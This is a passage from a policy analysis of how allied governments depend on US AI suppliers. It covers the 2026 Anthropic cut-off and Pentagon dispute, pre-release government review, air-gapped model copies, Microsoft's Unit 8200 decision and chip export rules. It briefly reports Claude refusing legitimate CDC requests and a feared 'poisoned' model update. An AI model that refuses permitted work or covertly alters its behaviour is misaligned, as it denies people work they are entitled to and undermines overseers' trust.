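A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security instructed US agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary could disable or degrade an AI system on which American personnel depend. It also ruled out material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security contrasts the memorandum with the order to Anthropic that cut allied governments off from a model important to their security. The United States can enforce such a standard because the companies are under its jurisdiction. An ally can write the same clause into a contract,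 but the supplier will still have to obey an American order.

### Government access before release

The June 12 letter withdrew models already on sale, while an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 could affect when foreign customers receive new ones. The order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can assess the risks to cybersecurity and national security. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The order disclaims any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

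OpenAI's next release tested how voluntary the arrangement was. The company showed the government its GPT-5.6 models and, at officials' request, released them on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

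The White House finalized the framework in August but has kept it secret. Semafor reported that the White House had no plans to publish the details, and CBS News reported in September that they were still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

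Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He does so in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis of October 13 (Conner 2026), and makes the case at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. The government sets the standards a model must meet, decides who may have it early and approves its general release date. Developers can refuse to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

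"Licensing" may be the wrong word, because a license normally rests on a statute and gives the applicant a decision it can challenge, and neither is the case here. Another Just Security essay argued that the executive order had to be voluntary, because the administration invoked no law that would have let it require permits and courts would quickly have stopped it from trying. Semafor's columnist suspects that the secrecy hides a framework that barely exists so far. Still, the GPT-5.6 release followed the pattern Conner describes. OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request and launched it broadly after the government agreed.

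For other states, the framework's effect on their access matters more than its label. The US government can examine a new model for weeks before an ally sees it, and may influence which foreign customers get it early. According to Conner, it is still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. An allied defense ministry planning around next year's American models therefore does not know whether it will get them, or on what terms.

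### What the supplier controls

Rented access gives a state almost no independence of operation when judged by the four questions about a supplier. The company can stop the service on its own, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it can make the company do so within an evening.

The company can also forbid particular uses while allowing others. Anthropic runs small AI systems called classifiers alongside Fable 5 to detect requests that look like harmful cybersecurity work. When they block a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Because this kind of filter checks each request, it could in principle let a ministry summarize documents but stop it from preparing a cyberattack. The US government's control in June was cruder, sorting users by nationality and then, on June 26, by whether they appeared on a list.

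Suppliers can see much of what their customers do. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It has also promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns. An allied agency that used the model to prepare an offensive operation would leave a record with an American company, which might regard the preparation as misuse. Nothing in the published commitments suggests that Anthropic would routinely report on allied governments, but the secrecy of their operations would depend on the company's judgment.

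When a supplier cuts off access to a model, the customer immediately loses the capability it provided but keeps any finished work, such as a list of vulnerabilities or a piece of software. In June 2026, customers could still fall back on Anthropic's older models, and they would have kept more capability if they had an open-weight model running on their own chips. A wider order could have removed the older Anthropic models too, since they also run on the supplier's servers.

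### Whether a brief and costly cut-off counts for much

One can object that the June episode was too short and too damaging to the United States to be a good guide to future cut-offs. It lasted 18 days and ended in a settlement. It affected Americans as much as foreigners and interrupted a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein thought from the start that the government would want to resolve the dispute quickly, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Rasser warns that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers toward cheaper Chinese models. Given these consequences, the US government will be reluctant to cut off its allies, and it did not aim this order at any ally's military operation.

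The reply is that the order showed the United States had both the power and the will to cut off access. Before June, a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that it would shut down a leading American product over a contested report or treat British and Chinese users alike, but it did both. Without wanting to hurt its allies, the government only had to care more about its own security concern than about their access. It would have a stronger reason to act in a crisis where an ally wanted to go against American wishes. Eighteen days is also a long time in military terms, more than twice as long as the pause in American intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025.

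The next cut-off could also disrupt Americans less. The June order hit them only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. If suppliers can sort their users reliably, Washington will be able to cut off foreigners, or customers from a single country, without interrupting American businesses. It would then face much less of the domestic pressure that helped end the June episode.

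## How AI companies limit military use by their customers

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to cut off customers the company wanted to keep. AI companies also restrict customers, including armed forces, for their own reasons. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models without restrictions. A state that depends on such a company must consider the aims of both the company and its government, which may differ.

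### Usage policies, refusals and updates

Most restrictions start with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. Anthropic gave the Defense Department a looser policy than its ordinary customers, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin in the company's suit against the government. By January 2026 this looser policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack people without a human approving each strike. An allied force that opened a commercial account would have had to accept the stricter ordinary policy.

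A company can respond to a breach by suspending the account, ending the contract or suing, but it has to detect the breach first. Detection is easiest when the company runs the model itself and can screen each request.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and because that behavior is part of the weights, every copy of the model has it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But the agency needed its supplier's help to do legitimate work. A customer with an open-weight model can usually remove refusals itself with some further training.

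The company also decides how its next model will behave and when to retire the current one. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the old one entirely, instead of patching it like ordinary software. Customers who rent the model must switch when the company retires it, while a customer with its own copy can keep using it but will fall behind newer models.

### Copies on isolated networks

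Armed forces keep classified information on networks with no connection to the public internet. To use a closed model there, they need a copy running inside the network, so that requests and answers never leave it. US national security agencies have used Claude Gov, a set of special versions of Claude, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

Anthropic has very little control over these copies. In the California case, the government did not dispute that the company's role ends once it provides the model to the department or a contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts. A monitoring tool assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Lin therefore called the department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit."

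In a May statement about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) also acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

The supplier still controls updates, technical support and licensing. The model in the isolated network does not degrade, but the department gets a better one only when the developer delivers it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The customer may also need the supplier's engineers when something breaks, and new chips when hardware fails or demand grows. If the license expires, the customer loses the right to use the model even if it still runs, and some software stops working without a valid license.

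American cloud companies also sell isolated systems to allies. In November 2025 Google Cloud announced a contract with NATO's communications agency for an "air-gapped" cloud, which needs no connection to the internet or to Google. It is meant to serve the alliance's analysis and training center in Poland. BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, chose the same product in May 2025, and Google has offered its Gemini models on it since August 2025. In 2024 Amazon agreed to build a cloud for top-secret data for Australia's defense and intelligence agencies, a project worth about two billion Australian dollars over a decade.

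These contracts are for cloud systems, and it is unclear from the announcements which frontier models, if any, the allied forces run on them. A system isolated from the internet may still depend on the supplier, whose staff may operate the servers. An ally that wants to operate the system independently needs its own staff to be able to run it, and needs a model installed before any dispute begins.

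### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had used Azure this way since 2022, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse*. Nine days after the report, Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibited such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a review.

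On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith presented the decision as a company's choice about its own products, writing that Microsoft "is not a government or a country." According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, employees and shareholders had also raised concerns.

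Microsoft had hosted the data for years but learned of the alleged surveillance from the press. Its investigators did not open the ministry's files, because the company had promised customers it would not. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, and found that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. A cloud supplier may therefore see less than it technically could, but only while it keeps its promise not to look.

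The unit seems to have lost little. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army confirmed this. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off did not damage the army's operational capabilities. The official had good reason to play down the loss, and there is no public account of how long the unit needed to rebuild the AI tools it had used on Azure.

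The unit had advantages that a user of a frontier model might lack. It had fifty days between the first report and the cut-off, while Anthropic's customers in June 2026 had no warning. Recordings are also easy to move, because one company's storage works much like another's. A frontier model may be harder to replace, because only a handful of companies offer one and software an agency has built around one model may work worse with another.

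### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

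The department's main objection was to a supplier having any say over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael later testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander could reasonably object to a rule that might require calling the supplier during an operation.

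On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its models or be designated a "supply chain risk," a status that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its models without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

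Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it challenged the designations in two courts.

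In the California case, the government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. It retreated from that claim because the company had no access to the deployed models, and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. She wrote that the department could choose another vendor but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

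The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, ruling two to one on September 25 that the Pentagon had acted lawfully. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also took seriously the risk that overly constrained models would shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

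Both designations rested on the same dispute. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, but Lin's judgment still blocks the ban on Anthropic across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

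The government's supporters have a point about dependence on suppliers, apart from any risk of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin answered that many defense software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

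That answer helps Anthropic, but it should worry foreign customers. If any supplier could alter its next model, an ally that buys from an American company has to trust both the company and the US government, which might order the change. Testing a new version before installing it helps, but testers mostly find the faults they look for, and few allies can test models as thoroughly as the Pentagon.

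### How NSPM-11 responds

Both cases were pending in June 2026 when Trump signed the memorandum against letting companies disable AI that US personnel depend on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors." It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. Agencies may also adapt open-source models or develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable.

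The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. This also applies to subcontractors, which matters because Anthropic often supplied the Pentagon through other firms. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the policies will become contract requirements.

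A company cannot switch off an isolated copy of its model. Trained refusals are harder for the government to deal with because they remain in the copy and in effect prevent some uses. The government can test for refusals before accepting a model and demand changes, but it needs the developer or a competitor to make them, so having several suppliers gives it an alternative if one won't.

### What a home government can do that a foreign customer cannot

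The US government can try to compel an American company to supply it, or pay another one instead. Most foreign governments have neither option, because their laws cannot compel a company in San Francisco to supply them and few countries have a domestic developer. France, whose armed forces can turn to Mistral, is an exception.

The Pentagon case only partly supports this distinction. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no one has tested whether the law can force a company to provide a model for uses the company has ruled out. The threat of losing billions of dollars did not change Anthropic's position. The Pentagon did not get the contract it wanted, even though it is the world's most powerful military customer and was dealing with a company in its own country.

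Replacing Anthropic went better for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. But the switch was slow. Hegseth allowed six months for it, and the department was apparently still removing Claude in late September. Even a producer state finds it hard to do without a company whose model is better than the alternatives, and the government continued to seek Anthropic's models. Michael wrote to Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a deal, and by April the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the Northern District of California ruling.

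But the Pentagon did not have to worry about losing Claude overnight. It had copies that Anthropic could not reach, other American suppliers and the legal power to make the dispute very expensive for the company. An ally that rents a model has none of these. Using several American suppliers can protect it against one company's objections, much as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move from Microsoft to Amazon, but not against Washington, which has jurisdiction over all of them.

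A contract can restrict a company's right to suspend service. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Israel's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the companies from suspending service even if Israel's use violates their ordinary terms. A similar clause would have made Microsoft's decision a breach of contract. Such a clause would let Israel claim damages, but it would not protect Israel from a US government order to cut off service.

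Besides contracts and diplomacy, a foreign government can use its authority over property on its own soil as leverage. In an emergency, it could seize a data center that houses an isolated copy of a model and keep the model running if it had the staff and the necessary keys, but it could not make the developer's engineers in California train the next model.

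## US export rules for AI chips from 2025 to 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models within hours. Export controls on AI chips take effect more slowly. If the US refuses an export license, a state can keep running the chips it already owns, but it cannot add to them or replace the ones that fail.

Those chips still depend partly on Nvidia, which writes and updates the software that lets programs use them and sells part of it by subscription. A state that loses this support can keep running the versions it has. Over time, however, new models may need newer software, and nobody will fix the security flaws in the old versions.

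A state that breaks a condition in an export license, such as a limit on which customers a data center may serve, risks losing the next shipment but keeps the chips it has, because the chips themselves don't enforce the license. Export licensing therefore gives Washington much more power over how a state acquires AI capability than over how it uses the capability it has. That would change if someone could disable the chips remotely.

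### Location checks and remote disabling

A location check would show the supplier roughly where a chip is. In the usual design, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip smuggled to Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away.

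Remote disabling would give suppliers further control over chips. In 2024 CNAS described chips that need a digital operating license, which the supplier would renew periodically and could withhold. The chip's owner would need the supplier's continuing consent, much like a customer who rents a model.

Neither the Commerce Department's January 2025 chip rule nor the main changes in its November 2026 rule include location checks or remote disabling. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require them for exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. This requirement does not cover remote disabling.

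In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips neither have nor should have kill switches or back doors, which hackers could exploit. At the time, American lawmakers wanted chip tracking, and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could already be tracked and shut down. In December 2025, Nvidia described new software that can report where chips are, but customers choose whether to install it.

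There is no public evidence that Nvidia can disable its customers' chips, although it has a commercial reason to deny that it can. Firmware updates are a more realistic worry. The chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could in principle release a version that disables them. An owner can reduce that risk by keeping the chips off the internet and testing each update on a few machines first.

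### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The most ambitious attempt to control where AI compute goes was a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country but exempted many buyers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a worldwide requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

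The rule sorted countries into three groups. The favored group was the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based in these countries could buy chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to companies based outside the group. They also had to promise not to rent outsiders enough compute to train one of the most advanced models.

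For countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for Macau, BIS kept its existing strict controls and would normally refuse a license.

All remaining countries formed a middle group. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 European Union members, among them Poland, a NATO ally that borders Russia and Ukraine.

A buyer in the middle group could receive a small quantity of chips each year without a license, provided that the exporter notified BIS of larger shipments. For more, the exporter needed a license. BIS would normally grant licenses until the country reached a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure US export rules use for chips) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent by giving Washington suitable security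 assurances.

Companies could get far more by becoming "validated end users," which meant accepting security requirements and a detailed government review. There were two versions:

- A company based in the favored group could build data centers almost anywhere under a single authorization. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.
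- A company based in the middle group could get an authorization for a particular country. Its allowance there rose from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, and did not count toward the country's cap.

Under the rule's percentages, an American company with computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could have placed the equivalent of 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's national cap. The cap was therefore meant to limit how much compute Polish buyers could own without American validation, not how much could operate in Poland.

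BIS also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would normally refuse a license to send them to a company based in a middle-group country. A favored-group company could keep its own weights in a middle-group country if it met the security requirements, so OpenAI could have run a model in Abu Dhabi but could not have given the weights to an Emirati company. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American rules, so a middle-group company that trained such a model would have needed American permission to send its weights to another country.

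Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that no one would have reason to steal weights when equally good ones were free to download. The rule also placed no new restrictions on API access, so middle-group states could have used the best American models but would have found it hard to obtain the weights.

### One country's cap in H100 chips

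To turn the cap into a number of chips, one needs the TPP of each chip. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.)

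Poland's cap was therefore 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls* gives the same figure. Security assurances could have raised the cap to 100,000.

BIS set the allowance for validated middle-group companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The allowance for late 2027, about 5.1 billion TPP or 320,000 H100s, thus indicates how large BIS expected a frontier cluster to be in late 2026. Poland's cap was 16 percent of that size.

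The largest clusters have grown faster than BIS expected. Oracle planned to install about 450,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. At a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, those chips would match the processing performance of about 1.1 million H100s. Poland's cap is a little over 4 percent of the computing power planned for that single site.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
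|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: yearly sales to one buyer without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| 2025 rule: cap for a middle-group country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 2025 rule: the same cap with security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 2025 rule: one validated middle-group company in one country, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| March 2026 draft: upper step of 200,000 GB300 chips | about 12,000,000,000 | 760,000 |
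| November 2026 rule: threshold for serving Chinese companies | 12,000,000 | 760 |

Even under a cap of 50,000 H100s, Poland could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control weights. This would have taken about two months with all the chips in one cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The model would not have been able to compete with the next generation.

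Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The weights of Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model, fill the memory of 35 H100s. At 64 chips per copy, which leaves room for answering requests, Poland could have run almost 800 copies at once under the cap. The cap would have kept a middle-group state from training frontier models but left its armed forces enough compute to use one.

### From non-enforcement to a withdrawn draft

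No country reached its cap. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime and issue a replacement "in the future," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The same day, BIS also discouraged customers from buying the main alternative to American chips, warning that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked violating US export controls.

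The formal rescission took another 18 months. Until then the rule remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

Policy toward China also loosened for a time. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, from likely refusal to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the United States was willing to consider allowing exports to China of the kind of chip it had planned to ration to Poland a year earlier.

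BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad in its regulatory agenda. News reports in March described a draft, apparently the same one, that would have required licenses worldwide, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Small orders would have gone through a simple review. Above the upper threshold, the buyer's government would have had to negotiate with Washington over security and investment in American AI.

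A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, based on Nvidia's published speed for 4-bit numbers. The upper step was therefore about 15 times the 2025 cap for a middle-group country. In that respect the draft was much more generous than the Diffusion Rule, but it would have extended license requirements to Britain, Japan and other allies that the earlier rule had largely exempted.

### The rule of November 2026

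BIS's replacement mainly concerns China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies based in China or to companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent. BIS reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data center in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

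BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, still applies the license requirement to exports of the chips themselves and does not treat each remote session as an export. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides these applications case by case.

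"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in the middle group receive more than twice that much every year without a license. The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3. BIS says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training.

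The total measured against the threshold includes data centers linked to share work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer across several buildings. The rule also applies to chips already delivered. If a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

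If a Malaysian data center keeps a Chinese customer, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop the center's next delivery of chips, though it can't shut the center down. To comply, operators must find out who owns their customers, which gives BIS a way to learn who uses American chips abroad.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company needs a license for the same chips. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS says it may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, including with import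 restrictions and new license requirements.

The November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the classification for model weights. A company in Poland can again buy American AI chips without a license, unless it plans to serve enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold.

BIS has kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology, according to Morrison Foerster. Washington therefore already has authority over chips made in Taiwan and only needs to add a license requirement to restrict another country's access to them.

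### Which Gulf states need licenses

Besides adding the five countries, the November rule restored an older license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS had extended its chip controls to these groups in October 2023, exempting countries also in either of two allied groups, A:5 and A:6. All six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) were in D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology, and none was exempt when the Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025.

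The Emirates' status under these rules has since become less clear. On July 10, 2026, the United States loosened its export controls on the country, making it easier to sell it Nvidia's AI chips, military equipment and satellites (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Gulf News called this an "export control upgrade" (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). If the upgrade put the Emirates in Country Group A:5 or A:6, the restored requirement does not apply to it. If it only added exceptions for certain sales, the requirement still applies, but exporters have to apply less often. The other five Gulf monarchies remain under the requirement, so Saudi Arabia still needs American permission to expand its data centers.

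### The American AI Exports Program and Congress

The Trump administration also began to promote exports while it was dismantling the Diffusion Rule. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, a group of companies proposes a package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and names the countries where it wants to sell. The group can then ask for federal help, such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support.

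The order requires each package to comply with export controls, so a buyer gets no exemption from licensing. The program may increase a buyer's dependence, since one group of American companies would supply its chips, cloud services and models. A state that bought American chips separately and ran an open-weight model on them would lose less if it were cut off.

Congress has mostly considered tighter controls. Besides the Chip Security Act, it is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of chips directly. The November rule covers remote use only through its controls on the chips themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. On December 3, the *Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval to put stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. Bills that don't pass by January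 3, 2027, lapse with the current Congress.

### Should Washington sort its customers into tiers?

The Biden administration defended the tiers mainly on security grounds. BIS argued that sending advanced models, or the means to make them, to any foreign country raises the risk of theft, especially for frontier models. If the largest clusters stayed in the United States and trusted countries, Washington could study each generation of models before the means to build it spread more widely. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted BIS to lower the quantity of chips that buyers could get without a license.

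Many chip and cloud companies objected to the rule. Nvidia opposed it outright, saying it would weaken America's lead. Microsoft objected to the caps but not to the security standards. Brad Smith, its president, warned in February 2025 that middle-group countries would turn to China if they couldn't count on American supply. The European Commission complained that the rule divided EU member states. The Trump administration raised similar objections in May 2025, saying the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

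China had few AI chips to export in 2025, which weakened the warning that buyers capped by the Diffusion Rule would turn to Chinese suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. That is only a few times what the rule would have allowed a single middle-group country. The warning is stronger over a decade, because guaranteed foreign customers would give Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of what buyers would have done when they reached the cap.

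The diplomatic objection holds regardless of how many chips China will produce. The Polish government had to explain to voters why the United States capped Poland at 50,000 chips but set no limit for Germany, although both countries are in NATO and the European Union. The cap also gained the United States little, since a Polish company that became a validated end user could have imported several times the national limit.

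The November rule still treats countries differently, but it gives fewer close allies reason to object. It singles out five countries, none of them in NATO or the European Union, and does not ration compute by country. But Washington no longer has a general way to keep foreign buyers from acquiring frontier-scale clusters. A Polish or Swiss company that has enough money and electricity and is willing to wait can now buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. Its future access is less certain, because Washington announced, abandoned, drafted, withdrew and replaced its chip rules within two years, about as long as a large data center can take to build.

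## Data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under US conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money, land and energy to host AI data centers on a scale that few other dependent states can match. They get the chips on terms they negotiated with the US government. Those terms separate four things that people tend to treat as one when they say a country "has" a data center.

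A data center's location determines whose police can enter it and whose grid powers it. The building and the chips may have different owners. The operator holds the administrator accounts, installs updates and decides which jobs run. The users are whoever has a right to the output. Amazon, for example, owns and operates data centers in the Emirates and rents them to customers from many countries. Whether a government can run its model independently depends mostly on who the operator is, because a government that cannot log in to its own chips has to ask someone else to run the model.

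### The Abu Dhabi campus

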